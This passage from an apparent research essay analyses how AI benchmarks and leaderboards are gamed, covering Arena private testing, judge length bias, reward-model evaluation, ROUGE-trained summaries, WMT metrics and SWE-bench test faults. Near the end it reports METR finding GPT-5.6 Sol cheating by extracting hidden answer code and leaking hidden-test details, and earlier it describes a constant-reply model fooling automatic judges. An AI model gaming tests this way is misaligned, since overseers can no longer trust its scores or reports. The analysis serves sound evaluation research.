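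Arena's ranks already account for some uncertainty. Singh and colleagues explain that a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, so models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. But these intervals are calculated as if each published score were the only one its maker had obtained, so after private testing they are centred too high.

### The Ladder

In machine-learning competitions, entrants submit many versions of a system and get a score for each on the same hidden test. An entrant can make random changes, keep the ones that raise the score, and climb the leaderboard without building a better system. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed an algorithm called the Ladder, which prevents much of this by giving entrants a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a large enough margin.

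The operator chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of each entrant's best published score. The operator scores each new version privately. If the score beats the record by more than the step, the operator rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it as the new record. Otherwise, the operator shows the old record again.

Suppose an entrant's record is 78%. A version that scores 78.6% hasn't beaten it by more than a point, so the leaderboard still shows 78%, and the entrant can't tell whether the change helped slightly or did harm. The next version scores 79.3%, which is more than a point higher, so the record becomes 79%. A third version scores 79.8% and changes nothing. Because the entrant can't see small lucky gains, it can't accumulate them by building on each one. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best published score grows only very slowly with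 the number of submissions.

The Ladder also hides small real improvements. A one-point step would have hidden most increases in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025, when the median increase was 0.8 points. This might not matter much, given how much of the leaders' scores may be luck. A bigger obstacle is that the Ladder needs a hidden test, and companies can score themselves on SWE-bench.

Arena could adapt the idea to private testing by telling a company a variant's score only when it beats the company's previous best by, say, 20 points. Most copies of the same model that scored higher by luck would fall short of that margin. A variant that voters preferred by 36 points would usually pass, even if they preferred it for its flattery.

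## Training on leaderboard data and pleasing automatic judges

When a company tests a variant on Arena from its own servers, Arena sends visitors' prompts to those servers, and the company can keep copies. Over several months, it can collect a large sample of the questions that decide the ranking and use them to train its next model. To check whether the training worked, it can use an automatic judge instead of waiting for votes.

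### Who receives the prompts

Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from how often its models appeared in battles. Google's models accounted for 19.2% of appearances and OpenAI's for 20.4%. All 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) accounted for 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models for 8.9%. Every prompt goes to two models, so OpenAI could have seen the prompts from as many as 41% of the battles.

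The number of battles a company's models appear in is only a rough guide to how much data the company receives. A company that runs its own model gets every prompt the model answers. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers often has to use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the battles its models took part in. The estimates therefore probably understate the advantage of companies like Google and OpenAI, which run their own models. But running a model provides only the prompts, so these companies also depend on Arena to publish or share the votes.

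Private testing increases a company's share of Arena's prompts. When the researchers went from one Cohere variant on the site to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also affects these shares when it decides how often to show each model and when to retire it. On one day in early 2025, a Google model appeared in 34% of the battles the researchers sampled. An OpenAI model reached the same figure on another day, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These are maximums from small daily samples (34 battles out of 100 in OpenAI's case), so luck has probably raised them, especially for companies with many models. Arena often retires older models without an announcement. By the researchers' count, it had retired 80% of proprietary models and 88% of open-weight ones.

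Old prompts are useful for training because visitors often repeat each other's questions. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of the prompts in an average month. Of the December prompts, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies.

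Recent leaderboard prompts are the most useful for training because the mix of prompts changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian went from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A company with last month's prompts knows which languages to train its model for. It can train on the prompts themselves, use them to decide how much of its other training data should be mathematics or Russian, or have a model write similar ones.

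Preparing a model for Arena's visitors differs from preparing it for a company's customers. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents. The researchers think companies probably train on Arena data, but have no direct evidence of how any particular company uses it.

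### Training on Arena data

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model further to make three versions. They trained one only on Cohere's usual mix of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. For the other two, they replaced 30% and 70% of that mix with samples from Arena battles. They trained each version for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples. They did not tune the settings or look for the best proportion of Arena data.

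They then gave each version the 500 ArenaHard prompts, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested all three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%. With 500 prompts the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain either increase. By Arena's formula, that gain against the same opponent is worth about 200 rating points, several times what a company could expect from testing 27 variants and publishing the best. The gain may be smaller with voters than with a judge model, but even a quarter of it would move a model up many places.

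Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to Arena and don't carry over to broader abilities. The first claim is well supported, because the model became much better at a test made from Arena prompts but no better at MMLU.

The evidence that the model lost quality is weak. If training on Arena data reduced its knowledge, the version with 70% Arena data should have done worst on MMLU, but it did better than the version with 30%. The researchers trained each version only once, and scores can differ by one or two points between training runs. They describe the three scores as very similar in their appendix. MMLU also doesn't measure the quality of answers to open questions. A fairer test for lost quality would cover what the Arena samples replaced, such as multilingual tasks and code.

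Some of the gain on ArenaHard may be real skill at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, and the Arena samples may have contained better answers than Cohere's own data. The gain may also come partly from a style that GPT-4o rates highly. People with time to check the answers could have separated these explanations, but no people judged the answers.

### Correcting a judge for length

Developers use judges like GPT-4o because they can compare thousands of answers within hours at little cost. AlpacaEval, one of the best-known benchmarks that use such a judge, began as a tool for developing Stanford's Alpaca model. For each of its 805 fixed instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

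AlpacaEval's designers knew that its automatic judge tended to score long answers higher, but they did not correct for this because people in their data had a similar preference. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit this bias in ways that human biases would probably not have allowed. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but it scored 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

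Their correction resembles the style control that Arena introduced a few months later. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log(odds that the judge prefers model m) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(length gap / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The first term compares the general strength of the model with that of the baseline, b. The second is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length gaps. Because tanh levels off, a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as just under 1. In the last term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, which may affect the two models differently. The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions over all the instructions with the length term set to zero.

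As an invented example, suppose a model is weaker than the baseline by 0.4 in log-odds, its φ is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer. Ignoring difficulty, its log-odds are −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.2, so it wins 55% of the time. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to 40%. Unlike Arena's style control, this method estimates a separate φ for every model, so a wordy model's correction depends on how the judge treated that model's own answers.

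With the correction, the baseline's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when the researchers changed how much detail they asked for. The correction also changed the rankings. A small open model from the company Snorkel had beaten Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0%, with answers almost twice as long. According to its name, the Snorkel model submitted the best of 16 answers. After the correction, it trailed Claude 3 Opus by 30.0% to 40.4%. The models that lost the most places were open ones that their developers had trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the hypothesis that such models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

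The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is promising, although with 38 models the improvement narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favour length, so agreeing with them does not prove that a bias has gone.

A company could also try to exploit the correction by cutting its weak answers short, so that the regression attributes their low scores to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps φ small reduced it to 12.2% without noticeably affecting models whose answers were not manipulated.

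Dubois and colleagues did not try to correct the judge's other biases, such as favouring lists or its own answers, but they did compare three judges. Mistral Large scored every model except the baseline higher than GPT-4 did, and the gap was largest for its own answers, which it scored at 45.5% against GPT-4's 32.7%. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order.

### One reply to every question

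*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model", which gives the same uninformative reply to every question, could get high scores from automatic judges. The model scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval, 83.0 on ArenaHard, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where a judge model marks each answer. These scores would have put it at or near the top of the leaderboards. The AlpacaEval score was the length-controlled figure, so correcting for length did not prevent the inflated result.

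Anyone who read two of the null model's answers would reject it, and no company would release it. The researchers present it as a proof of concept. They also mention the more realistic danger that someone could use language models to write cheating answers that are harder to notice.

That was in 2024, and both judges and defences have since changed. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that leading general-purpose judges still marked some replies with almost no content as correct, while judges that its researchers had trained to resist such replies mostly rejected them. This suggests that developers can train judges to resist a known trick.

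Ordinary biases have proved harder to remove. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 of them, including length, flattery, an assertive tone and appeals to authority, and found severe bias in most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was highly susceptible to several, as was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with one of the best records on standard tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and warned that these could count against models trained on less heavily formatted text.

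A judge can also favour whichever answer comes first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judges including some released in April 2026, therefore presents each pair in both orders. It also points out that RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models, always puts the preferred answer first. This doesn't matter for a reward model that scores each answer separately, but a judge that favours the first answer would score very well unless the tester varied the order.

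### A leaderboard for reward models

RewardBench is a leaderboard of reward models. Developers use it to choose one for training a chatbot, so a misleading rank can lower the chatbot's quality. The test consists of pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. A reward model's score is the share of pairs in which it rates that answer higher.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether this score predicts the result of training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for using a reward model to train a model to please people.) They picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, they had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 answers, then paired each reward model's top-ranked answer with one it ranked lower. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs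 and put the nine copies on Arena for six days under disguised names. They collected 12,190 votes in battles among these copies and three unmodified Llama models.

Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies with lower Arena scores. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original Llama model, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy.

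The result is striking, but it rests on only nine pairs of values, and a correlation from so few has to be larger than about 0.67 to pass the usual test of significance. The researchers also picked only strong reward models, and a score that separates good from bad can easily fail to separate good from slightly better. Voters decided which copies were worse, so the result concerns their preferences rather than accuracy.

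Frick and colleagues then looked for a better predictor. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives two measures for each reward model on hard prompts from Arena. One is the share of individual votes it predicts correctly, excluding ties. The other is how closely its ranking of 20 well-known chatbots matches their ranking by human votes.

| Reward model | Individual votes predicted | Rank correlation | Arena score after training |
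|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
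| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

In this table, the final scores correlate at about 0.7 with the share of votes predicted, and almost not at all with rank correlation. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model ranked the chatbots better than any other, yet training on its choices did not help at all. It could rank them well because its errors on single answers, like voters' careless mistakes, mostly cancelled out. But training uses its judgments of single answers, which were right only 56.6% of the time. LMArena suggests using accuracy on individual votes to choose a reward model for training, and rank correlation to choose one for evaluation.

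Frick and colleagues report that their best measures correlated with the results of training at 0.77 to 0.80. These correlations are probably too high, because the researchers compared many measures on the same nine results, so the winner's curse applies to the measures as well.

The same data suggest that votes are a risky training target. The researchers included a baseline, NaiveVerbosityModel, which prefers the longer answer. It predicted 59.8% of the votes on hard prompts, beating three of the nine reward models. When one of two answers was known to be right and the other wrong, it picked the right one only 46% of the time, and only 31% of the time in programming. Training a model to write what this baseline prefers would bring it somewhat closer to what voters like but move it away from correct programs.

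### What RewardBench 2 changed

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the test. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users, which developers could not have trained on. In most of the test, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. New sections cover factual accuracy and following exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Another section asks questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, to check that a reward model doesn't strongly prefer red to green.

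Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on the second version of the test than on the first. The researchers also found that scores on the two versions were less closely correlated for other developers' reward models than for ones they had trained themselves. They read this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that developers had fitted their reward models to the first test. That is plausible, but other developers also use more varied methods, which could weaken the correlation without such fitting.

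The RewardBench 2 score is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

It is a much poorer guide for training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced models that were about equally good. Some of the top scorers hardly helped, particularly when the reward model and the model being trained were derived from different models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-ranked reward model to their own model, instead of using that reward model directly.

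Differences in base model don't obviously explain the earlier result from Frick and colleagues. Skywork's smaller reward model didn't help, even though it was built from the same Llama 3.1 8B that they were training, while InternLM2-7B helped despite coming from another family. The two teams' different training methods may be part of the reason. Either way, a developer can't predict the effect of training from a reward model's rank.

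Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which the 2026 study found strong biases, has the highest score, 84.1 points, in the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published. A reward model can evidently score well at recognising right answers and still be swayed by how an answer is written.

### AutoEval

In 2026 Arena began to use a reward model of its own to score new models on the day they come out. It trained this predictor on millions of human votes, and says that for text it predicts people's choices 8 to 10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The system, AutoEval, has four steps:

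1. It samples real prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The predictor scores the new answer and the existing one, and turns the difference between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these predicted votes with the human votes for other models and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The probability in the third step follows the same kind of curve as Arena's formula. If the new answer scores 2.0 and the existing one 1.5, the predictor records a 62% preference for the new one, whereas a human visitor would cast a whole vote. The process takes less than an hour. Arena marks the resulting score as "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

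To test AutoEval, Arena trained a predictor on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation with the human results was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval identified the better of two more than 90% of the time when the real gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. Arena concludes that AutoEval is accurate enough for important decisions about model choice, such as picking the most promising candidates from a large pool before a full evaluation with human voters.

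This was a proper forecast, since the predictor had seen none of the models it ranked. But the developers of those models had presumably not tuned them against it. If companies used such a predictor to select or train their models, the correlation that Arena measured might no longer hold. Arena reports no test of this.

### Selecting and training against the predictor

If a company used the predictor only to choose among its variants, the predictions would probably keep most of their correlation with human votes. Prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 5 points would roughly fit the accuracy Arena reports. If the variants differ in true appeal by a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the worked example of private testing, about 94% of the predicted winner's lead would then be real, and the rest would disappear once people voted. The figure would be lower if the variants differed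 mainly in features that the predictor overrates, because its errors would then favour the same variants every time. It would also be lower if the company tested thousands of variants, which becomes practical when a score takes under an hour and needs no voters.

Training is more dangerous because, as in the overoptimisation experiments, it can produce answers unlike any that the predictor learned from. Results from older judges are another reason for doubt. A model that ignored every question scored over 80 on both length-controlled AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, whose correlations with Arena were about as high as AutoEval's. Those correlations came from models that answered the questions. In a milder case, nobody tried to exploit the Skywork reward model, which had a rank correlation of 0.95, but training on its choices still brought no improvement.

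AutoEval has some advantages over these predecessors. Arena trains its predictor on far more votes, can retrain it as new ones arrive, and draws prompts from live battles instead of a fixed list. Companies may also not get direct access to the predictor, but they could train a substitute, because Arena has published more than 100,000 battles with their full conversations. A substitute that learned from the same voters would probably share many of the predictor's errors.

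Human votes follow within days, so Arena would notice if a company's model did well with the predictor and badly with people. But the predictor learns from the voters, so it should also learn their weakness for length and confident mistakes. A company that trained against it could then teach its model a style that raises both the predicted score and the human score while the answers get worse. Arena would not notice, because the correlation between the two scores would stay high.

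Arena could settle much of this by running its own version of the Reddit summaries experiment. It would train a series of models to raise their predicted scores, enter them in ordinary battles, and have experts mark a sample of their answers. If the models' share of human votes stopped rising while their predicted scores continued to rise, companies would know how far they could trust the predictor. If their vote share kept rising while the experts' marks fell, voters would be favouring worse answers, and a more accurate predictor would only reproduce that preference.

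## Summaries, translations and code that score well and fail human review

Human review of high-scoring systems is better documented for summaries, translations and code than for chatbots. Most of these studies describe their raters and samples, which Surge AI did not do for its audit of Arena votes.

When reviewers mark down a system that scored well, there are two likely explanations. The developers may have exploited weaknesses in the measure, knowingly or not. Or the measure may always have left out something reviewers care about, so it would overrate even a system that nobody had tuned for it. Comparing the same system before and after optimisation is the best way to tell which explanation is right, but few studies do it.

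### Summaries trained on ROUGE

One that does is an early experiment with ROUGE, the word-overlap score for summaries. Paulus and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They began with imitation, in which the model learns to predict each next word of a human-written summary. From that starting point they trained one version by reinforcement learning, with ROUGE as the reward, and another on a mixture of both goals:

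mixed loss = γ × (ROUGE loss) + (1 − γ) × (imitation loss)

A loss is a quantity that training is meant to reduce, and γ sets the balance between the two losses. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's summary and the reference summary, even with other words in between. ROUGE-1 counts matching single words.

For 100 of the test articles, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. They did not know which model had written the summary.

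| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained only on ROUGE had the best scores on both measures and by far the worst readability. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix ended "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the more readable summary from the imitation-only version scored 41.58. The reference summary contains the words "in", "race" and "and", so these fragments could earn points, and ROUGE does not penalise bad grammar.

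The versions had the same design and starting point and differed only in their training goal, which is strong evidence that optimisation caused the loss of quality. But the mixture beat imitation on all four measures, so training on ROUGE was useful as long as a second goal kept the sentences intact. The raters did not score accuracy, though, and the mixture's summary of the same article included the nonsensical claim that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

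Chen and Bansal (*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, 2018) left the ROUGE-only version out of their table of competing systems because its summaries were hard to read. A leaderboard that ranked systems automatically would have included it. OpenAI later found a similar decline in quality when it optimised Reddit summaries for a reward model instead of ROUGE.

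### Translation metrics and human ranks

The WMT conference runs an annual machine translation contest in which many systems receive both automatic scores and human marks. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 from the organisers. The organisers could not afford to have people mark them all, so they used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human marking.

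For most language pairs, AutoRank combined five measures. Two were judge models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A. The other three, MetricX, XCOMET and CometKiwi, are metrics that their developers trained to predict human ratings of translations, much as a reward model predicts people's choices. The organisers first put each measure on a common scale:

rescaled score = (score − median score) / (best score − 25th-percentile score)

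They then averaged each system's rescaled scores and scaled the averages to run from 1 for the best system to the total number of systems for the worst.

The human raters included professional translators, linguists and paid bilingual speakers. For most language pairs, they marked each error in a passage of roughly 100 words as minor or major, then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Each system received between 326 and 450 of these scores per language pair.

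Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, came first in AutoRank for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. Its best result with them was between first and third place, for English to Korean. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT still did better with the raters than any other entry in the category for small, openly available models.

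The separate measures suggest where AutoRank went wrong. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, give these scores for English to Egyptian Arabic, where AutoRank placed seven systems above Gemini:

| Measure | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX (closer to zero is better) | −5.7 | −7.6 |
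| GPT-4.1 as judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A as judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| AutoRank (1 is best) | 1.0 | 5.6 |

Both judge models preferred Gemini, but the three trained metrics preferred Shy-hunyuan-MT by wide margins and outweighed them in the average.

A team can raise its score on a trained metric without any further training. Its system might write 100 translations of a passage, and the team would submit the one that the metric scores highest. In a common variant, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the metric compares the candidates with one another, and the team submits the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

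chosen translation = the c with the highest value of (1/n) × Σ metric(c, cⱼ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the candidates. Both methods are forms of best-of-n selection, so they favour both good translations and ones that the metric overrates. If the organisers then score entries with the same metric, or one with similar weaknesses, the overrated translations score too high again.

Eleven teams reported using minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, and nine mentioned selecting translations with metrics that need no reference translation. Laniqo, a system with 9 billion parameters, used both. For English to Czech, XCOMET gave Laniqo 0.608 and Gemini 0.574, but GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, gave Laniqo 69.9 and Gemini 91.5. The organisers had included judge models partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use metrics to choose their translations, but some teams had used the same judging method as a reward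 in training.

The preliminary report warned in August 2025, before the human results were out, that AutoRank might favour systems that select translations in this way. That does not clearly explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's results. The organisers' list of methods shows that its developers trained it on preferences between translations, and does not mention MBR or selection by a metric. The preferences may have come from one of the metrics, but the list doesn't give their origin. Algharb, which used MBR and selection by a metric, came first with the human raters for English to Chinese. Optimisation probably explains part of the gap between the two rankings, but nobody has shown this by having people rate Shy-hunyuan-MT before and after its tuning.

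Some of the judge models' errors had nothing to do with optimisation. The two judges gave the professional human translation into Icelandic an average of 72.9, the second-lowest score for a human translation among 13 language pairs. Human raters ranked it first, 20 points ahead of Gemini. Nobody had tuned Gemini or the human translator's work to produce this result. Command A scored the translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did, and may have been poor at Icelandic, which Cohere had not optimised it for.

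The human marks were not perfect either. The correlation between raters who marked the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and two language pairs had only one rater. Still, Gemini won with many separate groups of raters, so one careless group is unlikely to explain its lead.

In WMT's 2025 contest, human raters might never have seen a good system that had poor automatic scores. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every system except obviously bad outliers, which would prevent this.

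### Patches that pass the tests

SWE-bench accepts a model's repair, or patch, if it passes the project's tests, but in a real open-source project the maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the code.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts (plus or minus 19 points) passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. The researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and one did not correctly do what the task asked. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take a person 26 minutes on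 average, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for a whole task.

Four passing patches are too few for a reliable estimate, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects. METR (2026) corrected both weaknesses in March. It paid four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from models.

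The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points.

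The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some did not fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two are bugs that the tests missed. The tests were never meant to measure how well the code was written, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on this than Anthropic's models.

The gap shows that SWE-bench Verified is an incomplete measure of useful code, but it doesn't show that optimisation made the code worse. If companies had raised scores by sacrificing quality, the gap would probably have widened with newer models. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Claude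 Sonnet 4.5 also improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly by writing better code, which would not in itself have raised its test score.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, while human developers can usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The comparison also helped the models, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a fault in all four passing patches in the earlier study.

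### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a patch that a careful reviewer would accept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) details the February audit, which found serious faults in 82 of 138 difficult problems (59.4%). OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved these problems in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

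In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the original repair that a correct solution did not need. One test tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad because they checked for things that were not in the description. In one such case, the original patch had fixed three problems and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

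Even if the other 362 problems have no faults, 82 of the benchmark's 500 are faulty, or about 16%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%. METR's maintainers also looked at a few patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for one of 27 problems. This may be consistent with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counted problems that a good programmer could fail, while METR counted those where a model had written a good patch and the tests had rejected it. METR's sample was also small and not random.

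Memorised solutions, by contrast, raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. This can happen even if a company does not aim at the benchmark, because the projects are public and companies train on public code. Such memorisation inflates the score, but it is not evidence that optimisation has made the model's other code worse.

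OpenAI concludes that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real programming ability. The audit supports no longer using the benchmark to compare leading models, but it doesn't estimate how many points came from memorisation, so some of the recent gains may be real. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

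### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 270-hour score

The faults in SWE-bench Verified change scores by a few points, or perhaps tens of points. In June 2026, a decision about how to treat cheating changed one model's score more than twentyfold. METR (2026) was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person would need for it. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

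P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b log t)))

Here t is the task's length, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the results. The chance of success is 50% where a = b log t, and that value of t is the horizon.

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its trial submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. A scoring program that checked only the final result would have counted these attempts as successes.

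METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting these attempts as failures may underrate the model, because it might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have done them all. Leaving them out avoids both problems, but it left METR without data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed results can move the curve a long way.

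METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so users may see more or less cheating than METR found in its tests.

In METR's earlier study of maintainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on SWE-bench Verified when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. Those patches had passed the tests within the rules, but the maintainers applied a higher standard. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules, so its 270-hour figure is a clear case of a gamed measure.

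It is less clear that optimising for scores taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat. METR suggested in its 2025 study that raising scores on automatically scored benchmarks might encourage this kind of behaviour, and reinforcement learning often uses the same sort of scoring. But METR did not compare versions of the model from before and after such training, as Paulus and colleagues did with their summariser.

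METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

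## Why companies and leaderboard operators keep aiming at the score

The companies know about most of these faults. OpenAI itself published the audit of SWE-bench Verified, and Zuckerberg has called many benchmarks easy to game. They still tune models for scores and quote the results because they can lose business by ignoring a benchmark, even one they doubt.

### Rewarding one task out of two

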